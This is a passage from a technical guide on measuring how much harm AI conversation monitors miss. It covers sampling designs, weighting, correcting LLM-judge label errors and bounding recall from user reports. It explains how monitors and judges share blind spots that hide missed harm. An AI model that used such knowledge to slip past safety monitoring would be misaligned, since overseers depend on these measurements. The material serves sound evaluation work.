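Here p is the harmful share, and 96 is (1.96 / 0.2)². The longer version of their paper (2023) also gives the costs of greater accuracy:

| Harmful share | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

For monitor A, with an elusion rate of 0.04%, meeting the 20% goal requires about 240,000 labels and would put recall between 56% and 65%. Wei and colleagues' annotator labeled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, 240,000 labels would take 400 hours, but conversations with an AI model would probably take longer to label because they are usually longer than Reddit comments.

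The formula also shows that accuracy depends on the number of harmful cases in the sample. When harm is rare, meeting the 20% goal requires about 96 harmful cases, whatever their exact share. An evaluator can therefore plan a sample by estimating how many harmful cases it is likely to contain.

For planning, Webber's formula for the standard error of recall can be rearranged as:

standard error of recall ≈ recall × (1 − recall) × √(e₁² + e₀²)

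e₁ and e₀ are the standard errors of the catches and of the misses, each as a fraction of its own estimate. With four misses found, e₀ is about 50%, and recall for A has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Labeling only 400 of A's 2,000 flags would make e₁ about 7%, and the standard error of recall would still be 12 points. The evaluator could skip the other 1,600 labels or use them on unflagged conversations. In one of Webber's examples, giving 80% of the labels to unflagged items produced nearly the narrowest possible interval for monitors of varying quality, but made precision harder to estimate.

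Sampling all traffic without regard to the flags, as the Bluesky audit did for recall, is less efficient. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the variance of the recall estimate is then recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (labels × prevalence). For A, 10,000 labels would contain about ten harmful conversations, giving a standard error of about 15 points. But an evaluator can reuse the same sample for any number of monitors, including ones that don't exist yet.

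### Using a score to choose what to label

Most unflagged conversations are obviously harmless, and a score can help reviewers avoid spending their time on them. The score can come from the monitor itself, a different classifier or a language model. The evaluator divides the unflagged items into strata by score, samples at random within each one, and adds up the estimated misses:

misses = sum over strata of (items in the stratum × harmful labels ÷ labels)

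Wei and colleagues stress that a bad score makes this estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still decide what is harmful and each stratum counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring conversations that A left unflagged contain 320 of its 400 misses, and the other 978,000 contain 80. The score is very good, since 80% of the misses are in the top 2% of unflagged conversations. The evaluator labels 5,000 conversations from each of these two strata.

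The high-score stratum should yield about 80 harmful conversations, which gives an estimate of 320 misses, with a 95% interval of about 260 to 380. In the low-score stratum, a sample of 5,000 contains 0.4 harmful conversations on average, and about two samples in three contain none. If the sample contains none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 / 5,000 × 978,000 = 587 misses in that stratum. Recall could then be as low as 600 / (600 + 320 + 587), or about 40%.

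A plain random sample with four finds has the same lower limit on recall, about 40%, if that limit is also a one-sided 95% limit. So the score didn't help rule out low recall, but it did help rule out high recall, because at least 260 misses means recall is at most 70%.

A good score helps only where it is informative. Here it separates the top 20,000 conversations from the rest, but it doesn't help identify which of the remaining 978,000 are harmful. Those have to be sampled at random again, and harmful cases are even rarer among them. These conversations may also include the misses that matter most, since disguised requests are the most likely to get a low score.

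When a sample from the low-score stratum contains no harmful cases, the textbook interval treats the number of misses there as exactly zero. It then puts recall between 61% and 70%, which excludes the true value of 60%. Finding no harmful cases in that sample is the most likely outcome of this design.

### Dividing labels between strata

The standard error is smallest when the evaluator gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a harmful share p. In the example, about 2,200 of the 10,000 labels go to the high-score stratum and 7,800 to the other. The standard error of the number of misses is then about 110, compared with 130 for an even split and 200 for a plain random sample. If the evaluator found no harmful cases in the low-score stratum, the upper limit on misses there would be 377 instead of 587, which would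 raise the lower limit for recall to 46%.

Most of the labels go to the low-score stratum, even though harm is rarer there. A conversation's chance of selection should be proportional to the standard deviation in its stratum, which is close to the square root of p when harm is rare. A conversation in the high-score stratum is 196 times as likely to be harmful as one in the low-score stratum, but it should have only about 14 times the chance of selection.

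Nobody knows the harmful shares in advance, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in each stratum and use the results to divide the remaining labels. They add one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless label to each pilot so that every stratum gets some of the remaining labels. They tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter caught 33% of the toxic comments, although its accuracy was nearly 95%. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those that remained, and estimating that share to within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling. With eight strata of equal size and 50 pilot labels in each, it took about 940 labels using scores from a fine-tuned language model and 1,242 using scores from a simple word-based model.

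The savings were smaller on real traffic. When Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using scores from a model trained on a seventh, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The method would also work poorly for harm as rare as A's misses. In the low-score stratum, a pilot of 50 labels would almost certainly include no harmful cases, and adding the imaginary labels would then put the estimated harmful share at 2%, over 200 times too high. Nearly all the remaining labels would go to that stratum. The final estimate would still be unbiased, but stratifying would lose most of its benefit. For rare harm, it is better to allocate labels using a rough guess based on earlier samples than using a small pilot.

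The Reddit study also shows how much a recall estimate depends on labeling the flagged cases. Wei and colleagues had incomplete records of removed comments, so they assumed every removal was correct, which makes their recall figures upper limits. In r/legaladvice, moderators had removed 7.65% of comments, and 1.5% of those still visible were personal attacks, so recall was at most 84%. But those moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a fifth of the removals had been personal attacks, recall would have been about 50%.

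The intervals in that study also look too narrow. For r/politics, Wei and colleagues report that recall is at most 9.9%, with an interval of 9.2% to 10.7%, from 400 labels. By their own estimates, measuring the share of visible attacks to within 20% would take 1,033 labels, so 400 labels would measure it to within about 32%. The recall interval should be more like 8% to 14%.

### Weighting each label

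Strata are a special case of a more general method. If the evaluator knows each item's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being drawn into the sample, the estimate is:

misses = sum over harmful items in the sample of 1 ÷ inclusion probability

In the example with an even split, a conversation in the high-score stratum has a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each harmful conversation found there represents four misses. In the low-score stratum the chance is about 1 in 196, so a single find adds about 196 misses to the estimate and lowers recall from 65% to 54%. Evaluators should count such a find in full even if it looks like a fluke, because otherwise the estimate won't be right on average.

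Every item needs a nonzero chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for items that can't be drawn, and the estimate then covers only the others. This is why Blair and Maron's figure is an upper bound. Items are also excluded if a company samples only conversations above some score, deletes certain conversations before reviewers can see them, or leaves out languages its reviewers don't read. The evaluator can still estimate recall for the rest, but has to say what the estimate leaves out.

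### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest uses score-weighted sampling every day to measure how many views go to content that breaks its policies. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe in their paper on the system, each item viewed that day gets a weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favors widely viewed and suspicious items, and in production both are 1. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of being selected. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

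An item's chance of being picked on any one draw is its weight divided by the total weight. (To avoid storing the whole population, the system can give each item a random key, −ln(U) ÷ weight, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the items with the smallest keys.) A language model labels the sample, and the estimate is:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ draw chance) ÷ sum of (views ÷ draw chance)

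The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the chance that an item was drawn corrects for drawing suspicious items more often, so the safety models' scores affect the estimate's precision but not its average value.

Very unequal weights make a sample less useful than its size suggests. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² ÷ (sum of a²), where a = views ÷ draw chance

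If 99 items have a = 1 and one has a = 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one item dominates the estimate.

To choose settings for a new policy, Pinterest's team decides how small a change it needs to detect and works out the effective sample size this requires. It then runs a pilot for a few days with γ at 0 and at 1. Raising γ brings more violations into the sample, and the team chooses the smallest value that yields enough of them while keeping the effective sample size above the required level.

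A simulation shows why restraint is sensible. The population had 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and each sample had 10,000 labels.

| γ | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval | Effective size as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | about 1.9 times the width at γ = 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | (baseline) | 43% |
| 2 | more than 1.9% | about 15% narrower | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times as wide | about 1% |

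At γ = 4, violations make up a fifth of the sample, but the recall estimate is worse than when sampling ignores the score. The rare low-scoring violations carry very large weights, so the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include one. In production, setting γ to 1 raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

The Pinterest team also simulated a score that had become much less accurate. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the interval became 63% wider as the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations. Neither measure detects harm that gets low scores and never appears in the sample. Pinterest resamples each day's labels to get intervals that are more reliable when a few labels have heavy weights, but resampling can't add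 a kind of harm that the sample missed.

### From prevalence to recall

Pinterest's system estimates prevalence, but an evaluator can get recall from the same kind of sample by recording whether the monitor flagged each item:

recall = sum over flagged harmful items of (1 ÷ inclusion probability) ÷ sum over all harmful items of (1 ÷ inclusion probability)

The record should show what the monitor decided at the time, since rerunning a later version would measure that version's recall. If the monitor removes what it flags, any harmful cases in a sample of visible content are misses. The evaluator must then count the correct removals separately, over the same time period and in the same unit as the misses, and add them to both the numerator and the denominator of recall.

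Recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by posts or by views. Suppose a monitor puts warning labels on 600 of 1,000 harmful posts. The labeled posts average 50 views each, and the 400 missed posts average 200. Recall is 60% by posts but only 30,000 / 110,000, or 27%, by views. To calculate recall by views, the evaluator multiplies each term in both sums in the recall estimate by the item's views.

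Recall by views suits a monitor that adds warnings or limits sharing, if the aim is to measure how much of the harmful content people saw had been acted on. It can be badly misleading for a monitor that removes posts. The faster such a monitor acts, the fewer views the posts it catches get, and if it removed every caught post before anyone saw it, its recall by views would be zero. For these monitors, the evaluator should count posts or estimate how many views the removed posts would have had.

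A sample designed for one unit is also inefficient for the other. Pinterest's sample favors widely viewed posts, so an estimate of recall by posts would give a very large weight to a harmful post with few views. Posts that nobody viewed that day cannot be selected, so the estimate would cover only posts that somebody saw. Views rarely matter for private chats with an AI model, but choosing whether to count conversations or users raises similar problems, because one persistent user can account for many harmful conversations.

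### Letting the labels guide the sampling

Pinterest fixes its sampling weights before each day's labeling begins, whereas Marchant and Rubinstein's method, adaptive importance sampling, updates them as labels come in. It starts from the monitor's scores and draws a small batch of items for labeling. It then uses the labels to revise its estimate of how likely each item is to be harmful, and chooses the next batch based on those estimates. Each label is weighted based on the item's chance of being drawn at the time, so changing the sampling weights doesn't bias the result in the long run.

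Their formula for the best draw chances covers many measures. For recall with equally weighted items, it works out to:

draw chance ∝ √(probability of harm) × (recall if the item is unflagged, 1 − recall if it is flagged)

The same square root appears in the rule for dividing labels between strata. Because of the other factor, the evaluator should concentrate more on unflagged items when the monitor's recall is higher. Since recall and the probabilities are unknown, the method uses its current estimates of them, and it keeps every relevant chance of selection above zero in case those estimates are wrong.

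Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven datasets, including one on credit card fraud and several on matching records between databases. The most unbalanced had 3,381 negative items for every positive one. After 2,000 labels, their method estimated the F1 score with the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on six of the seven. On one dataset of product listings, plain random sampling and a simple stratified design each had an average squared error at least ten times that of their method. With 5,000 labels on the same dataset, precision-recall curves from random sampling varied too much to be useful, while those from their method stayed close to the true curve.

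The experiments did not test recall on its own, though the F1 score and the curves both depend on it. Most of the improvement came from using scores at all, and when the scores were already accurate, fixed weights did about as well as adaptive ones. The mathematical guarantees apply to large samples, and a sample with only three or four low-scoring harmful cases is effectively small. If the model confidently assigns a low probability to a whole kind of harm, the method will rarely sample examples of it and will be slow to correct the error.

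A simple safeguard is to reserve part of the labeling budget for plain random sampling, which Marchant and Rubinstein suggest for evaluators who want to reuse the labels for other measures. If one draw in five is purely random, no item's weight can be more than five times what it would be in a plain random sample, so a single harmful case with a low score can't dominate the estimate. The random draws also provide labeled items that were chosen independently of the current monitor's scores, which will be useful for evaluating a new monitor.

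## Correcting for errors in the new labels

The estimates in the previous section rely on every label being correct. Labelers make mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a very low error rate can make a recall estimate badly wrong.

Suppose an LLM judge labels all 998,000 conversations that monitor A left unflagged, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly marking 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. It marks 360 of the 400 real misses and 998 harmless conversations, or 1,358 in all. If people have correctly labeled A's flags, the evaluator calculates recall as 600 / 1,958, or 31%, when true recall is 60%.

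The judge is right about 99.9% of these conversations, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's estimate of a share can be too high or too low by as much as the judge's error rate. Here the error rate is about 0.1%, more than double the 0.04% share the evaluator is trying to measure.

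Nearly all the error comes from false marks, because the judge overlooks only 40 misses but wrongly reports 998. A human reviewer with the same error rates who read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would report about 14 misses instead of 4. A second reviewer could easily correct this by checking only those 14. Reading everything the judge labeled to find its false marks would take too much work, so evaluators usually estimate its error rates and correct for them.

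### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let p be the true harmful share of the items, s the share of harmful items that the labeler catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks. The share of all items that it marks is then:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

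p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, m is 0.1360%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.0401%, which is 400 of the 998,000 conversations. Recall is then 60% again.

The evaluator has to estimate s and f from a validation set, which is a set of items that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share:

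variance of p = [m(1 − m) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ n₁] ÷ (s − f)²

Here n is the number of conversations with only the judge's label, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations in the validation set. If the judge has labeled every unflagged conversation, the first term disappears. When harm is rare, p² is close to 0 and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from f. With 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations in the validation set, uncertainty about f contributes a standard error of about 350 misses, while uncertainty about s contributes about 13.

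A standard error of 350 on an estimate of 400 is very large. If the judge wrongly marks 10 of the 10,000 harmless conversations, the 95% interval for f is 0.048% to 0.184%. At the low end, the corrected number of misses is 977 and recall is 38%. At the high end, the formula gives a negative number of misses, because the expected number of false marks is larger than the total number of marks the judge made. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a classifier of similar review comments, set such results to zero. Doing the same here would give 100% recall. The interval of 38% to 100% is wider than the 37% to 85% that the evaluator got from 10,000 human labels without a judge.

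The correction works much better when the thing being counted is common. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it to estimate the share of road crashes that involved animals, and came within 0.001 of the true rate. That is a good result where the rate is between 4% and 14%. Among A's unflagged conversations, an error of 0.001 would be about 1,000 misses, more than twice the actual number of 400.

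Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking s − f before trusting a correction, because the correction divides by s − f and a small value magnifies every error. This check isn't enough when harm is rare; in the example, the correction fails even with an excellent s − f of 0.899. The evaluator should also compare f with m. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues report that Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of m. In the example, f is about three quarters of m.

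### Where the error rates come from

A's misses are probably harder for the judge to recognize than A's catches, so validating the judge on A's flags, which people have already labeled, would probably overstate its sensitivity to the misses. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the harmful conversations that A flagged and 60% of those that A missed. It then marks 240 real misses and 998 harmless conversations as harmful. The formula gives 400 misses with the correct sensitivity of 60%, but only about 250 with the 95% measured on A's flags, which makes A's recall appear to be 70%.

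The false-mark rate can also bias the estimate in the other direction. The harmless conversations that A flagged tend to look suspicious, so the judge might wrongly mark 2% of them as harmful. Applying that rate to the unflagged conversations predicts about 20,000 false marks, which puts the corrected number of misses far below zero. The evaluator therefore needs to draw the validation set from the unflagged conversations, using the same sampling method as for the main estimate. If that method samples some conversations more often than others, the evaluator needs to use the same weights when calculating the error rates.

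Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid even if the validation set contains a larger share of harmful cases than the main sample, as long as the judge treats harmful items the same way in both sets, and likewise for harmless items. The extra harmful cases therefore have to be as difficult as the ones the evaluator is counting, which is hard to arrange when the monitor missed the cases being counted.

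*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that a judge can make many more errors on some kinds of cases than on others. A small language model labeled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. It wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings as remote but missed 55% of the remote ones. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. Anyone who checked only the postings it marked as remote would have found it very precise. A judge could similarly miss long conversations in which the harmful request appears once.

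An evaluator can apply the formula separately to groups of cases with similar difficulty, such as short conversations and long ones. Each group then needs its own error rates, and estimating them requires harmful cases from that group in the validation set. Evaluators may not have found enough harmful cases to do this.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't assume constant error rates. The judge labels a large number of items, and people label a small random sample of the same population. The evaluator measures how far the judge's labels are from the human ones in that sample and subtracts the difference:

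harmful share = judge's share over all items − (judge's share in the human sample − human share in the human sample)

Suppose people label 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find 4 harmful ones, while the judge marks 14 of the same 10,000 as harmful. The judge's share is too high by 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.136% leaves 0.036%, or 360 misses. This estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, if the human labels are correct and the sample is random.

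The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of (judge's label − human label) ÷ human labels + variance of judge's labels ÷ judge's labels)

The method reduces the number of human labels needed only if the difference between the human and judge labels varies less than the human labels do. In the example, people and the judge disagree on about 10 conversations in 10,000, while only 4 are harmful, so the difference varies more. The standard error is about 320 misses with the method, compared with 200 when the evaluator ignores the judge.

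A tuned version fixes this by giving the judge less weight:

harmful share = human share + λ × (judge's share over all items − judge's share in the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. When harm is rare and the judge has labeled nearly everything, the best λ is close to the share of the judge's marks that are correct, here 27%. The estimate becomes 389 misses, with a standard error of about 175.

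*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for all three methods. The table applies them to A's unflagged conversations. It shows how many random human labels each method needs to match the precision of 10,000 human labels alone, if the judge catches 90% of harmful cases.

| Harmless items wrongly marked | Judge's marks that are correct | Rogan-Gladen | Original method | Tuned method |
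|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 313,000 | 248,000 | 9,700 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 32,000 | 26,000 | 7,600 |
| 0.01% | 78% | 4,200 | 3,500 | 3,000 |

For rare harm, the share of human labels that the tuned method saves is roughly the judge's sensitivity times the share of its marks that are correct. In the middle row that is 0.9 × 0.27, or 24%. A judge whose marks are mostly wrong can't save half the labels. This agrees with a more general proof by Dorner and colleagues that no unbiased method can save more than half if the judge is less accurate than the model under evaluation. Monitor A is wrong about only 0.04% of the conversations it leaves unflagged, so a judge has to be extremely accurate to help much.

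The table assumes the evaluator knows the best λ. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimating λ from a small sample can make the tuned method worse than using human labels alone. It can also make the intervals too narrow if the same labels are used both to choose λ and to compute the estimate. Even in a sample of 10,000, almost all the information about λ comes from the 4 harmful conversations. Setting λ from earlier rounds of labeling is safer, because any value chosen without looking at the current human labels keeps the estimate unbiased.

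Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, while Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference, but their results don't conflict. Rogan-Gladen stays valid if the validation set has a different share of harmful cases, and prediction-powered inference is more precise if the human-labeled sample is random. Prediction-powered inference is usually better for estimating misses, because it is easier for an evaluator to draw a random sample than to keep error rates constant.

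### Choosing what people read

Both methods use the judge's labels in the calculation but not to choose which conversations people read. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that people may then read conversations that the judge has already labeled correctly. Active methods use the judge's labels to help choose the conversations, and correct for this by dividing each human label by its inclusion probability, as in the previous section.

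The simplest design of this kind is the stratified sample from the previous section, with the judge's mark as the score. People read all 1,358 conversations that the judge marked, which removes the false marks and confirms 360 misses. Recall can therefore be at most 600 / 960, or 63%. People then read a random 10,000 of the 996,642 conversations that the judge passed over. The full set of 996,642 contains only 40 misses, so the sample will probably contain none. If it does contain none, the rule of three gives at most about 300 further misses, and recall is at least 48%. A plain random sample of 10,000 gave a range of about 40% to 85%.

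This makes much better use of the judge than either correction does, and it requires about 1,400 extra human labels. The second sample is essential because without it, every harmful case the judge missed would count as harmless.

### Filling gaps in old labels

Search researchers have tried using models to label the documents that their pools missed. In an early experiment with modern language models, *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (MacAvaney and Soldaini, 2023) kept only one known relevant passage per query from three TREC collections and had models judge other passages by comparing them with it. On the 2019 collection, treating every other passage as irrelevant produced a ranking of search systems that correlated at −0.20 with the ranking from the full labels. Using a prompted model to fill in the missing labels raised the correlation to 0.90.

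The labels were poor, with an F1 score of 0.63 at best. MacAvaney and Soldaini concluded that the labels were probably inadequate for estimating recall, because the models couldn't reliably find the less obvious relevant passages. Like missing labels, these errors matter less for a ranking than for a recall figure.

Judges have improved a lot since then, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports replacing some human labels with judge labels. Pinterest's judge had an F1 score within about 0.5% of its human reviewers' score on sets labeled by policy experts. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, was accurate enough on one benchmark of chatbot answers for corrected judge labels to beat human labels alone. On a harder benchmark, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although the strongest came close.

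Such results provide little evidence about rare harm. In an expert-labeled set with 1,000 harmless items, a judge would wrongly mark about one as harmful if f were 0.1%, and probably none if f were 0.01%. The set can't distinguish these two judges, yet the first needs two and a half times as many human labels as the second in the table above. An evaluator who wants to fill gaps in an old labeled set should therefore have people check every item that the judge marks as harmful. The evaluator can add the confirmed cases to the set, but shouldn't record the unmarked items as harmless, because no one has checked them.

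Some validation sets also contain fewer human labels than they seem to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 test cases for code quality. A model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39. When another model is validated against such a set, the result partly measures its agreement with the labeling model rather than with human experts.

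### When the judge and the monitor miss the same cases

A judge can make a monitor look better than it is by missing the same harmful cases. If the monitor itself is the judge, it finds no misses and its measured recall is 100%. MacAvaney and Soldaini mention the same problem in search, where a model that judges relevance would favor any system that uses it for ranking. This is probably why the TREC run in the first section ranked much higher with a language model as judge than with people.

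Suppose monitor A catches 600 harmful cases and misses 400, so its true recall is 60%. The judge has the same base model as A and finds only 100 of the misses. People read everything the judge marked and confirm those 100, so A's recall appears to be 600 / 700, or 86%. The Rogan-Gladen correction hardly helps if the evaluator measured the judge's sensitivity on A's catches. If that sensitivity was 95%, the correction raises the estimated number of misses from 100 to 105, and estimated recall is still 85%.

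Shared training data can have the same effect, for instance if the developer trained the monitor on the judge's labels, and so can a shared reading of the policy. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's food and drink ordering assistant. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while people found 23 distinct defects. The language model that assigned quality scores had often detected such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or in confirming an order. But its instructions offered only three categories, none of which fit, and it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use those scores.

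If a company gives the monitor and the judge the same summary of its policy, any kind of harm the summary omits can similarly go undetected by both. No correction can recover those cases from the labels, because the Rogan-Gladen formula has no positive labels to adjust when the marked share is zero, as Zhang and colleagues note. Reading the judge's written reasons as well as its labels might reveal the omission.

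Evaluators can look for shared blind spots in several ways:

- **A judge from another model family.** This can find harm that one family of models tends to miss. If a second judge marks conversations that the first passed over, and people confirm 180 of them as harmful, recall in the example falls from 86% to at most 68%. Finding nothing new is weak evidence, because different families often have trouble with the same material. Fiedler used judges from two families to grade biology answers by two models, one of them from the same family as one judge. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers for that model, with s − f at 0.18 and 0.09, than for the other, at 0.53 and 0.38. So the difficulty came mostly from the answers and not from the family resemblance.
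- **Blind human review of conversations that both passed over.** This can find any harm that people recognize, including kinds that all models miss. In the example, 300 misses remain among about 997,000 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain three on average, and the chance of finding none is only about 5%. A sample of 1,000 would usually contain none and would settle very little.
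- **The judge's sensitivity on known misses.** If people have found some of the monitor's misses without the judge's help, the evaluator can check how many of them the judge marks. A much lower share than on the monitor's catches is a direct sign of a shared blind spot, but with only a handful of known misses the comparison is rough.

Human reviewers shouldn't know what the monitor or the judge decided. In Farahat's audit, a reader who could see the salary seemed to let it influence whether a job counted as remote, although the evidence was not conclusive. Reviewers also miss more harmful cases when nearly everything they read is harmless. Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this problem in medical image labeling in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They recommend giving labelers regular feedback on items with known answers and making positives more common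 among those items than in the real queue.

Prediction-powered inference is fairly safe from circularity, because its random human-labeled sample includes conversations that the judge didn't flag. If the judge and the monitor miss the same cases, the judge is less useful and the confidence interval is wider, but the estimate isn't biased.

### Errors and disagreements

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disputes. In content moderation, reviewers often disagree, and some apparent labeling errors are different readings of the policy. When experts at Pinterest reviewed the judge's false positives, most were borderline content and few were clearly harmless.

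Recall can change a lot depending on whether borderline cases count as harmful. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are borderline, and monitor A flags 60 of those 200. Another 600 borderline conversations currently count as harmless, and A flags 100 of them.

| Reading of the policy | Harmful conversations | Caught by A | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: no borderline cases count | 800 | 540 | 68% |
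| Current | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Broad: all borderline cases count | 1,600 | 700 | 44% |

A's flags are the same in every row. Counting more borderline cases as harmful lowers recall here because A catches a smaller share of them than of the clear cases. A monitor that readily flags borderline content could gain recall from a broader definition of harmful.

A correction can't show which reading of the policy is right. If the judge applies the policy broadly and the reviewers apply it strictly, the Rogan-Gladen formula treats the extra cases the judge flags as false positives and corrects for them, so the result is recall under the reviewers' reading. If the reviewers then adopt a broader reading, the judge's measured error rate drops even though the judge hasn't changed.

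The evaluator can separate errors from disagreements by returning disputed conversations to the reviewers who labeled them and pointing out the relevant passage and policy rule. Reviewers will usually change the label if they overlooked the passage. If they read it and still disagree, they are interpreting the policy differently, and someone with authority over the policy has to decide. More labels won't settle the dispute, so the evaluator should calculate recall under each plausible interpretation.

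It also helps to count how many labels would have to change to alter the conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for experiments on language models and found that changing 7 of 600 labels would erase one of the measured differences. Recall estimates for rare harm can be even more sensitive to individual labels. If a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains four misses, relabeling one borderline miss as harmless raises A's estimated recall from 60% to 67%.

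## What reports, overlaps and planted cases can show without a random sample

Evaluators often have no random sample of unflagged items, because nobody paid for one or because the company deleted the conversations. They may still have user reports, cases that other monitors caught, and test cases that someone wrote. They can use these records to bound recall or, with stronger assumptions, to estimate it.

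Suppose the million conversations in the invented population take place on a messaging service where users can report each other. Users have reported 400 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and reviewers have confirmed all 400. Monitor A, whose true recall is still 60%, flags conversations without removing them, and it had flagged 300 of the 400. The company has also run A on 200 harmful conversations written as tests, and A flagged 180 of them.

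| Record | What it gives for A | Kind of result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of missed cases | At most 86% | Upper bound | The reports were real misses, and the count of catches is complete |
| All confirmed reports | 75% | Estimate | Reported cases are a random draw from all harmful cases |
| Overlap between A and B | 70% | Estimate | A and B catch cases independently |
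| Planted cases | 90% | Estimate for those cases only | None, unless the evaluator extends it to live harm |

### A ceiling from confirmed reports

If a user reports a conversation that the monitor didn't flag, and reviewers confirm that it broke the policy, the monitor missed it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Aayush Agarwal, Daron Veer Singh Sohi and Linda Cornelison of Meta, uses this to derive a ceiling on recall. The paper reports no data. Let T be the number of harmful cases the monitor caught and C the number of confirmed misses. The true number of misses is at least C, so:

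recall ≤ T ÷ (T + C)

A has 600 catches and 100 confirmed misses, so its recall is at most 600 / 700, or 86%.

People mostly report harm that is obvious or that upsets them, and many never report anything. That would bias an estimate, but it only raises the ceiling. With 20 confirmed misses instead of 100, the ceiling would be 97%. With all 400, it would be 60%, which is A's true recall. No pattern of reporting can lower it further, because users can't report more real misses than exist. The evaluator can also calculate the ceiling before all the reports arrive, since later ones can only lower it.

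Some confirmed reports may not be real misses. The user may have supplied evidence that the monitor never had, the policy may have changed since, or the reviewer may have made a mistake. If at most a share δ of the confirmed misses are of this kind, the ceiling becomes:

recall ≤ T ÷ (T + (1 − δ) × C)

If δ is 20%, A's ceiling rises from 86% to 88%. An evaluator who can't measure δ can instead calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. If the company had promised 90% recall, A could have at most 66 misses alongside its 600 catches. It has 100 confirmed misses, so it falls short of 90% unless more than a third of them are mistaken.

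The count of catches, T, needs equal care because the ceiling on recall rises with it. If reviewers have labeled only a sample of the flags, the evaluator should use an upper limit for T rather than the best estimate. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which all 100 of a platform's removals are correct and users have found 5 misses. If a sample happened to put precision at 95%, the calculated ceiling would be 95%, below the true recall of 95.2%. When precision is high, the evaluator can count every flag as a catch. In another of their examples, a platform with 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses has at most 88% recall, however accurate the removals were.

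A more serious mistake is to leave out harmful items that the company caught by another route. Suppose the company wants the recall of its whole system, and account suspensions have dealt with 200 of the 400 harmful conversations that A missed. The system's recall is then 80%. If users report 180 of the remaining 200 and the evaluator counts only A's catches, the formula gives 600 / 780, or 77%, which is below the true value. The evaluator therefore has to list every route by which the company acts on harm. (This doesn't arise when the question is about A alone, since A did miss those 200 conversations.)

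Confirmed misses from any source lower the ceiling on A's recall. Monitor B caught 150 harmful conversations that A missed. Suppose 50 of these are among the 100 that users reported. A then has 150 + 100 − 50 = 200 known misses, and the ceiling falls to 600 / 800, or 75%.

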